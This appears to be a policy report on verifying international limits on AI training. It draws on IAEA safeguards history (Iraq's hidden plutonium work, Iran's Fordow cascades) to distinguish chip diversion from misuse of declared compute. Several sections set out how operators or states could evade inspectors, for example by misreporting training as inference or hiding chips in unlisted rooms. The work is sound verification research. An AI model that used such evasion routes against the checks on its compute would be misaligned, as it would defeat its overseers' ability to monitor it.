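# Diversion of AI Chips and Misuse of Declared Compute

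## Nuclear safeguards, AI chips and two ways to cheat

Governments that agreed to prohibit some kinds of AI training would want to check on one another. The natural place to start is the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. A party could still break the agreement in two ways. It could move chips to a site that inspectors do not know about, or it could leave every chip in place and run the prohibited training on them.

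The second way to cheat is to misuse declared chips. For example, inspectors visit a data center in January, count 30,000 AI chips, record the serial numbers and seal the racks. In July they find the same 30,000 serial numbers and unbroken seals. Between the two visits, the operator used the chips to train a model that the agreement prohibits, copied the finished model to a disk and took it away. Both counts were correct, but nothing in the inspectors' notes shows that the training took place.

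Nuclear inspectors have lived with a similar pair of problems for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, uses the word safeguards for the inspections, measurements and records by which it checks that nuclear material and plants stay in peaceful use. Under a "comprehensive" agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. For such states the IAEA (2022) lists three objectives in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

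1. to detect diversion of declared material, that is, material which the state has reported to the agency and then removes from its declared place or use;
2. to detect undeclared production or processing of material inside declared plants;
3. to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for the agency's governing board, gives the same list. An inspector who weighs the declared uranium and finds all of it present has addressed the first objective but learned little about the other two. A reactor operator can put unreported uranium into the core and later take out plutonium without removing anything from the declared stock, and a secret plant has no declared stock to weigh.

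This list applies fairly well to AI chips. Chips can leave the place where their owner declared them (diversion). They can stay there but be used for prohibited work (misuse of declared compute, where "compute" means computing power). And a state can run a hidden site with diverted chips or with chips that nobody declared.

According to its glossary, the IAEA aims to provide credible rather than absolute assurance, and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. This suggests that a verifier of AI agreements (the inspectorate or state that does the checking) could hardly promise more.

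People who design checks for AI divide the problem in much the same way. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as claimed and that the company has no hidden compute, and a company could cheat on either. Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works at scale, and Lifland rates his confidence in the argument as "medium".

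### Chips, models and what a registry records

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type originally designed to draw images, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one task. A data center is a building that houses computers, along with their power supply and cooling. It may hold several clusters or none, since many data centers do no AI training.

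An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets their values. To train a language model, the chips compute a prediction of the next piece of a text, measure the error, adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. The first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips apply them to a user's question to produce an answer. After training, the weights are a file that the operator can copy like any other.

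Training and inference run largely on the same hardware, which accounts for much of the difficulty of verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for halting the development of very powerful AI, says in its *Summary* of a technical paper on verification that most chips that can run AI can also train it, so an operator's claim to do only inference must be checked. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient at pretraining, if they worked at all, but MIRI expects that a determined state might manage to use them anyway. MIRI would prefer chips deliberately designed so that they cannot train AI.

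A chip registry lists each chip's type, serial number, location and holder. Inspectors check the list against the chips in the data center. In MIRI's low-tech version, they count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras. In a more technical version, the chips exchange signals with several distant servers, and the delays show roughly where each chip is. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because so few firms make advanced chips that a regulator can monitor the supply.

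All of this is hardware accounting, which tracks which chips exist, how many there are, where they are, and who holds them. Use accounting is a separate task, in which the verifier compares the computation that the declared chips could have done with the work their owner declared. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import figures are relevant to hardware accounting. The power figures are relevant to use accounting because they give a rough indication of how heavily the chips are used, though they don't show what the chips are computing.

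### From chips to FLOP

To say whether a given set of chips could have trained a given model, one needs a common measure. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Engineers rate a chip by its peak FLOP per second, and they measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. No run keeps its chips at the peak, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. The total is then a simple product:

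total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

For Nvidia's H100, a round figure for the peak is 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, over the 86,400 seconds in a day, one H100 does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

Both inputs are approximate. The peak depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers, and 40% is a working assumption. A team that reaches only 30% needs a third more time for the same run.

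Newer chips are faster than the H100, which serves here only as a unit of computing power. A chip with twice the H100's peak rate counts as two H100-equivalents, so a registry has to record the type of every chip as well as the number of chips.

A training threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule prohibits or regulates a training run. The table uses two round thresholds as examples, and its figures apply when all the chips work on a single run.

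| H100-equivalents | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 386 | 3,858 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 | 289 |
| 30,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 | 29 |

Suppose that the 30,000 chips in the opening example were H100s and that the agreement prohibited training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The operator would have needed about 96 days to reach that limit, a little over half of the chips' time between the January and July inspections. The rest could have gone to whatever inference the operator had declared. On these numbers, an operator could cheat without removing any chips or interrupting service to customers.

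MIRI calls training compute, measured in FLOP, a useful but imperfect proxy for a model's capability. It expects that regulators will have to revise which chips they monitor as algorithms improve.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

No binding treaty limiting AI training appears to be in force as of early December 2026, so evidence on how inspectors might fare under one has to come from nuclear inspections, export controls, technical proposals and some early experiments. Political interest in such a treaty is recent and growing.

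On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his second essay in three months on slowing AI development. He argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and those who govern it. He called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei still regards an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable.

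A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and no date.

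The two men propose limits on capability or perplexity, not on the number of chips. An inspector cannot tell from a chip registry whether a developer has crossed such a limit, because that depends on what the developer trained.

There is also a dispute over who would have to be inspected. Lifland's (2026) reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably cannot slow down for that long alone. Checks on domestic companies can rely on courts and regulators, and MIRI expects such companies to be less willing to break the law, whereas an agreement with China would have to withstand a state that set out to cheat.

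The US and Chinese governments have a dialogue on AI and not much more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported its creation in September. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

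Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

Researchers from the US and China have set out three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

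The main restraint now operating on AI compute is American export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires licences for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever they operate. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives this as the position before the latest rule. Policy has both tightened and loosened this year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. According to TechRadar, Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers can now obtain under licence.

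Then on 16 November BIS released a rule against remote access, in which Chinese and other restricted companies rent, in third countries, the computing power they cannot import. BIS scheduled the rule to take effect on publication three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of peak computing rate. TechCrunch estimated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. At the conversion above, 750 H100s do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year.

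Under this rule, chips already installed in a foreign data center can require a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes, even if they are still where the exporter sent them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The licence requirement depends mainly on who the customer is, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that data centers make on their customers. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, and applying that exemption requires someone to establish what the chips are running.

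## How nuclear inspectors separate diversion from misuse

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1972 model text called INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, inspectors must be able to detect, in good time, the diversion of significant amounts of nuclear material for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase is included because inspectors who discover that material is missing can rarely show that it went into a weapon.

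For these agreements, the IAEA glossary defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities, either to make nuclear explosives or for unknown purposes. It defines misuse as the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared plant. Its example is an operator who puts unreported uranium ("targets") in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium.

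### How far "diversion" reaches in law

The legal meaning of diversion may be wider than this. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022), a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that it covers any use of nuclear material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, even if nobody moves the material or the state never declared it. He starts from ordinary English, in which to divert something can mean to use it for a different purpose. He also notes that a 1961 IAEA document applied the word to facilities and equipment as well as to material, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, refers to the diversion of "nuclear energy". Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared but didn't. If the word covered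 only declared material, Carlson says, a state could escape the ban on weapons by not declaring its uranium.

He was objecting partly to the glossary's 2001 edition, which described diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. The definition in the 2022 edition, which came out four months after his paper, no longer mentions declared material or a facility, but the agency's list of objectives still does.

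If Carlson is right, a state that secretly makes plutonium for a bomb in a declared reactor has committed both diversion and misuse. Inspectors still have a practical reason to distinguish the two, because measuring the declared stock mainly helps them detect diversion.

The breadth of the definition also affects what the IAEA has to prove. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". According to Carlson, the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. The board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself. Carlson takes the standard to be the balance of probabilities, so a gap in the evidence isn't enough by itself.

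By 2022 the board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It did not find South Korea non-compliant in 2004 or Egypt in 2005–8, though both had failed to declare material or activities and the board considered the breaches very serious. Carlson says such failures can result from poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings. An undeclared enrichment plant would be much harder to explain this way.

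### How a plant can balance its books and still cheat

Inspectors check for missing material roughly as an auditor checks a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what the plant received, and subtract what it shipped and what is still there at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant processes uranium without losses and everyone measures perfectly. The table shows an honest year and two dishonest ones, in kilograms of uranium. The inspectors know the declared receipts and shipments, and they measure the stock themselves.

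| | Honest year | Operator diverts 50 kg | Operator secretly processes 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Declared receipts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *Undeclared feed* | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Declared shipments | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| *Undeclared removals* | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Closing stock | 300 | 250 | 300 |
| **Inspectors' balance** | **0** | **50** | **0** |

If an operator diverts 50 kg of uranium, the closing stock is 50 kg short. But if the operator brings in 100 kg of undeclared uranium and takes the same amount out before the next stocktaking, the two flows cancel and the balance is zero. More accurate scales wouldn't reveal the undeclared uranium, because the inspectors' measurements are already correct.

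Real plants never balance this neatly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in pipes or ends up in waste. An operator can try to hide a theft inside the normal discrepancy, perhaps by taking a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Its glossary also lists other concealment methods, including falsified records, dummy fuel, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. All of these methods hide a shortage, which doesn't arise when an operator processes only undeclared material.

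Accountancy does help against misuse that changes the declared material. Enrichment is a good example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. An enrichment plant splits the uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a residue, called tails, with a lower share. Suppose a plant feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7 kg of uranium-235, and leaves tails of 0.3%. If *P* is the mass of product and *x* its enrichment, the uranium-235 must add up:

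7 = *P* × *x* + (1,000 − *P*) × 0.003

If the operator enriches the uranium to the declared 4%, the product weighs about 108 kg (*P*) and the tails about 892 kg. If the operator secretly enriches it to 20% instead, *P* is only about 20 kg and the tails weigh about 980 kg. The total is 1,000 kg either way, so inspectors who checked only the total weight would miss the change, but those who also measured the product's enrichment would detect it immediately. The operator could evade both checks by bringing in another 1,000 kg of undeclared uranium, enriching that, and removing both the product and the tails, so that the declared cylinders still matched the records.

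If a reactor operator leaves declared fuel in the core for longer than reported, the fuel contains more plutonium and is more radioactive than it should be, and inspectors can measure the radiation. The IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991) describes how inspectors checked research reactor fuel in October 1991 by comparing its radioactivity with the irradiation that Iraq had declared. They still had to check thirteen assemblies that were hard to reach. Inspectors can use such measurements to learn the history of the declared fuel, but not necessarily what else was in the reactor.

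### Secret fuel in a safeguarded Iraqi reactor

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. It declared several installations, including the IRT-5000 research reactor, at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. The IAEA inspected them twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne led one of the inspection teams the IAEA sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes.

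The secret plutonium work at Tuwaitha became known that summer. According to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), Iraqi engineers made three fuel elements from undeclared natural uranium between December 1988 and February 1989. The elements closely resembled a type of ordinary fuel, and the Iraqis said the casings came from dummy elements supplied by the Soviet Union. The engineers placed the three elements in the beryllium reflector, which surrounds the reactor core and sends escaping neutrons back towards the fuel.

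The Iraqis irradiated one of the three elements for 22 days, spread over seven weeks in early 1989, and got about 0.5 grams of plutonium from it. The other two spent 50 days in the reactor between September 1989 and January 1990 and yielded about 2.2 grams. The Iraqis said they had temporarily taken elements out so that IAEA inspectors would not see them. Chemists then separated the plutonium in Building 9 at Tuwaitha, a laboratory the inspectors had no access to.

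This is an example of the last column of the table. Neither the uranium nor the plutonium ever entered the accounts, and the declared fuel stayed where it was.

Iraq extracted another 2.3 grams of plutonium by dissolving a fuel assembly that the IAEA had known about. The agency had exempted the assembly from safeguards in 1986, as INFCIRC/153 allows for limited quantities. The three amounts total 5 grams, which agrees with *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Thorne gives six grams. Iraq was learning how to do the chemistry, and had less than a thousandth of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its planning figure for the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

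The figures also depend heavily on what Iraqi officials said. The officials claimed to have destroyed the reactor's operating records, but the inspectors found empty, unburned files and didn't believe the claim. The fourth inspection team therefore considered the amount of irradiated and reprocessed fuel uncertain.

It had good reason to be suspicious. Two more elements, containing 7.9 kg of natural uranium, had been in the reactor for 37 days in the autumn of 1990, and Iraq had not yet extracted their plutonium when the war began. Iraqi staff put them in a steel cylinder full of water and drove them around in a truck to keep them away from the first three inspection teams. During the first inspection, the truck was inside the Tuwaitha complex and moved whenever the inspectors did. The fourth team found the elements on 8 August 1991, in a storage tank that Iraq had not declared to the earlier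 teams.

#### What could have exposed it earlier

Iraq admitted the plutonium work under pressure, not because routine inspections had exposed it. The pressure grew out of intelligence about uranium enrichment. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. As Thorne recounts, the second team chased a convoy that was carrying the equipment away and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Facing tighter sanctions, Iraq handed over a much longer declaration on 7 July, which mentioned plutonium separation. More details followed three weeks later.

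Unannounced visits might have detected the irradiation, though one visit probably wouldn't have been enough. The three elements spent 72 days under irradiation between February 1989 and January 1990. Inspectors arriving on a random day in those twelve months would have had about a 20% chance of finding an element in use. Four independent visits would have raised the chance to about 58%. Both figures assume that the staff could not remove the elements while the inspectors waited at the gate, and that the inspectors would have recognised elements that resembled ordinary fuel.

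Inspectors can also monitor the reactor's power. A monitor on the cooling system measures how fast the water flows and how much it warms up, which gives the reactor's heat output. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes up to about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. By this rule, the 5-megawatt IRT-5000 could have made at most about 1.5 kg in 300 days at full power. Iraq also planned a 40-megawatt reactor, which by the same calculation could have made up to about 12 kg a year, enough for a weapon.

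Power monitoring helps detect a state that runs a large reactor harder or longer than it declares, but it would probably not have detected Iraq's undeclared uranium targets. A few kilograms of natural uranium at the edge of the core add little heat, and the operators could have irradiated them while running the reactor on its normal schedule.

Inspectors would have had a better chance with access to Building 9. Work with dissolved fuel tends to leave traces, so they could have wiped surfaces there and sent the samples to a laboratory. They could also have compared the building with its declared design and asked what its shielded cells were for. But Iraq had not declared the building, and inspections in those years concentrated on places that states had declared.

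### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build one bomb quickly, using highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. This would have been diversion in the narrowest sense, since the IAEA had records of the fuel and had inspected it regularly.

The uranium was attractive because it was already highly enriched. The IAEA Bulletin (1994) lists 208 spent fuel assemblies that the agency later removed from Iraq. Of these, 96 had been made with uranium enriched to 80% and 38 with uranium enriched to 93%. Iraq also had fresh fuel.

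Inspectors who counted and measured this fuel would have had a good chance of noticing that some was missing, but they came only every six months or so. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs one to three weeks to turn fresh highly enriched uranium oxide into metal parts for a weapon, and one to three months if the uranium is in irradiated fuel. In principle, Iraq could have let inspectors count the fuel, started work when they left, and finished the metal parts before they came back.

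However, these estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they leave out the time to assemble the bomb. The seventh inspection team concluded that Iraq had not yet developed a working weapon. Coalition aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991 and put the main buildings out of action.

Iraq admitted to the crash programme only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons effort, fled to Jordan. By then inspectors had been in the country for more than four years with exceptional powers. They had been able to check the fuel without knowing about the plan. According to a later assessment published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, inspectors had "verified and fully accounted for" all nuclear material of significance to the weapons programme. The IAEA finished removing the weapon-usable material in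 February 1994.

During the bombing, Iraqi staff moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. When the first inspectors came in May 1991, the Iraqis readily told them where it was and helped them measure it. The fuel had left its declared location but had not gone into a weapon. This fits Carlson's view that diversion depends on purpose as well as location, and it shows why inspectors need to be able to find and measure material after it has moved.

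### What the IAEA changed after 1991

The plutonium experiments were a small part of what inspectors found in Iraq. The larger effort was to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. The fourth team estimated that one of them, Tarmiya, could have made 15 kg of highly enriched uranium a year once complete. Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported, according to Thorne.

The IAEA concluded that mainly checking declared material at declared plants was no longer enough. In 1993 it began a reform, Programme 93+2, to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, since an accurate list of uranium stocks can still leave some out.

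Until 1992, a state had to give the IAEA preliminary design information for a new plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. It must now do so as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises construction. This lets inspectors follow the work and compare the building with the drawings before pipes and concrete hide anything important. The state must also report later changes in design or operation that are relevant to safeguards. The IAEA keeps a list of essential equipment for each plant so that inspectors know which items affect what the plant can do.

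Other measures needed the consent of each state. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. It gives inspectors access to any place on the site of a declared nuclear plant, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for an inspection. Inspectors could use it to visit a building like the laboratory where Iraq separated its plutonium. The protocol also requires a state to report the amount, use and location of certain exempted material, including material under the kind of exemption that Iraq exploited.

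Inspectors now also routinely take environmental samples. They wipe walls, floors and equipment with small cloths, and laboratories then examine single particles of uranium or plutonium from the cloths. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, far too little to affect a material balance, but its isotopes show how enriched the uranium is. Removing every such particle from a building is very difficult.

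A particle in a sample can show that highly enriched uranium was present without showing who made it or how much there was. In 1991, several samples from Tuwaitha and its surroundings contained uranium enriched to about 93% that did not match the French reactor fuel kept there. The IAEA thought it extremely unlikely that Iraq had made this uranium, and Iraq denied ever having had any. The seventh inspection team left the question open.

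In Iraq, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers than it has elsewhere. From 1992 to 1994, the agency phased in a monitoring plan with unannounced visits to known and previously uninspected places, interviews with staff at work, and samples of air, water and vegetation. Even so, FAS notes from the IAEA's reports that finding "no indication" of prohibited work does not show that there is none.

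Elsewhere, the IAEA gradually moved from standard inspection schedules for each type of plant to a plan for each country. It works out the plausible routes to material for a bomb, then decides which steps to look for. One IAEA example combines several kinds of cheating. A state takes declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden site. An inspector who could only count the fuel would have one chance to catch this, and the other measures add chances at the later steps.

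### Changed pipes at Fordow

Inspectors used several of these methods together in January 2023 at Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had declared the plant, and the IAEA inspected it often. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate isotopes. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, and they can also connect cascades to one another. They can change how much the gas is enriched by changing these connections, without adding or removing centrifuges.

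On 21 January, IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way substantially different from what it had declared. The cascades were producing uranium enriched to as much as 60%, as Iran had declared. The IAEA told its board that Iran should have reported the change in advance. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, but the duty to report such changes came from its basic safeguards agreement.

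The day after the visit, inspectors took environmental samples at the plant that contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Iran said the enrichment had fluctuated unintentionally, either when it began making 60% uranium in November 2022 or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. This is possible, since an unstable cascade can briefly produce small amounts of more highly enriched gas. In May 2023 the IAEA reported that its information was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage.

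The changed connections are much stronger evidence of a breach than the particles, because inspectors saw the connections directly and could compare them with Iran's declaration. A count of the centrifuges would not have revealed the change, and the next material balance might have come too late if Iran had used the new arrangement to produce weapons-grade uranium quickly. The inspectors found the change because they knew how Iran had declared the cascades to be connected and arrived without warning.

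## What diversion and misuse mean for AI chips

At Fordow, Iran kept its centrifuges where it had declared them, but inspectors objected to how it had connected them. An agreement on AI training would need terms exact enough to cover similar cases, because chip owners can cheat in ways other than removing chips from a site. They can rent the chips out, report them as scrap, move them to another floor, or describe one kind of work as another.

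The terms have these meanings here:

- *Diversion* is the removal of declared chips from their declared place without telling the verifier. The chips usually go to a hidden site.
- *Misuse of declared compute* is prohibited or unreported work on chips that remain in their declared place.
- *Never-declared chips* are chips that no holder has ever reported to the verifier.

This sense of diversion is narrower than the one Carlson finds in nuclear law, which could also cover misuse and chips that were never declared. The narrow sense is more useful to inspectors because, of the three, only diversion leaves a declared site short of chips.

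An operator can try to account for missing chips with a false report. Suppose it reports that 500 chips have burned out but sends them to a hidden site. The registry then matches the chips that remain, but this is still diversion, because the 500 chips were on the registry and the report of their destruction was false. Moving chips is not diversion if the operator tells the verifier about the move and the new site is open to inspection.

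### Four ways to break a rule on AI compute

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier paper on the subject, distinguished unauthorised training from unauthorised data centers.

 

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divided the problem more finely. They modified an IAEA framework until its parts together left no logical gap. Their report is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

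The goal is for all large-scale use of AI compute to follow the rules. Any such use is either declared or undeclared. A party can describe a declared use falsely, or truthfully declare a use that breaks a rule. An undeclared use can be on a cluster that the verifier knows about or on one that it doesn't. If the verifier can rule out all four kinds of cheating, the party has committed no large-scale violation.

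| Part of the framework | How a party could cheat | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | It declares work on its chips but describes the work falsely | Misuse |
| 1.B | It describes the work truthfully, but the work breaks a rule | Misuse |
| 2.A | It does work on declared clusters that it does not declare | Misuse |
| 2.B | It uses a cluster that it has not declared | Diversion if the chips came from a declared site; otherwise never-declared chips |

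Honest but prohibited work (1.B) breaks the rules even though it is declared truthfully. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that openly declares an AI service and hopes nobody notices that it lacks a required approval. Another company might truthfully declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Nuclear safeguards have less need for this category because they mostly require states to report what they do with nuclear material and keep it out of weapons.

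The framework has no separate part for diversion. Chips in a warehouse aren't training models, so their removal matters only if they end up in an undeclared cluster. Inspections to confirm that nobody has sent chips to such a cluster come under 2.B. The IAEA lists diversion separately because missing uranium can itself be used in a bomb.

The framework covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A party could therefore exceed a limit by combining smaller violations. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, it could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported training on declared chips and another 6 × 10^25 at a hidden site, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

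Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold each time the framework splits. The limit would then be 5 × 10^25 FLOP each for declared and undeclared use, and 2.5 × 10^25 for each of the four parts. This closes the loophole, but the verifier has to find much smaller violations. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and only about 72 to reach 2.5 × 10^25.

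### Why a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium

An AI chip resembles a centrifuge or a reactor in that it is a machine that makes a product, in this case a set of model weights, and can start another training run after finishing one. It differs in this way from highly enriched uranium, the scarcest ingredient of a bomb, because a given kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb.

The arithmetic is similar too. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and the total depends on the number of machines and how long they run:

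enrichment work = centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year × years

It takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work to turn natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. If each centrifuge does one unit a year, 5,000 centrifuges need a year and 10,000 need six months. Chips involve the same trade-off between number and time. The IAEA can plan around 8 kg of plutonium, but nobody can say how many chips are dangerous without also saying how long they would run.

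This gives inspectors some time to find missing chips. If 10,000 H100-equivalents disappeared, inspectors who noticed the next day would have most of a year before whoever took them could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. A prepared state that diverts fresh highly enriched uranium might need only weeks to make metal parts for a weapon. If 100,000 H100-equivalents disappeared, inspectors would have only about a month.

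A reactor is a better comparison when a party cheats while also doing legitimate work. Iraq did this at Tuwaitha, and an operator could do it by training a prohibited model on its spare chips.

The analogy is much weaker for inputs and outputs. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and puts out uranium, and inspectors can weigh both and measure their enrichment. A training run takes in electricity, data and code. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for these instead of compute, but electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up very little space.

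The product, a trained model, is no easier to track. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The copy emits no radiation and leaves no particles for inspectors to find in swipe samples from a data center. Inspectors also cannot recover the model by seizing the chips, whereas the IAEA could remove Iraq's uranium from the country.

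Iran had to change pipes to connect its centrifuge cascades differently, and inspectors could see the pipes. But an operator can switch a suitable cluster from inference to training by loading different software. The closest physical equivalent to the pipes is the network between chips, because pretraining a large model needs very fast connections, while much inference can use slower ones. An inspector who finds a very fast network in a cluster declared for inference has a reason to ask questions, but not proof of misuse.

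### Hard cases

#### Chips in an unlisted room

Suppose an operator moves 2,000 chips from the listed hall of a data center to a locked room on the same floor. Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster (the equipment) from the data center (the building), and they include undeclared clusters inside known data centers under 2.B. If the registry lists halls or racks, the operator has diverted the chips, but if it lists only street addresses, the operator can argue that they never left their declared place.

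The registry should record which room each chip is in, and inspectors need access to the rest of the building. Inspectors at Tuwaitha had no such access to Building 9. If an operator fills a locked room with new chips that it never registered, rather than with chips from the listed hall, they are never-declared chips, and no chips will be missing from the hall.

#### Training reported as inference

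An operator that trains a model and reports the work as inference has misused declared compute. The report is false, so the case belongs under 1.A. If the operator reports that the chips were idle, the training is an undeclared use of a declared cluster and belongs under 2.A. This distinction matters in practice because the verifier can test a specific claim that the chips ran inference, but must establish whether chips reported as idle did any work at all.

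Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the operator adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is technically inference. A run that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the attempts and 4 × 10^25 for the adjustments exceeds a limit of 10^26 only if the rule counts both. The agreement therefore has to specify in advance whether the operator may report the attempts as inference.

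#### A permitted run that continues

Suppose a company has permission to train a model with up to 10^26 FLOP. It reports that it stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP but keeps going. With 30,000 H100-equivalents, it passes the limit after about ten more days.

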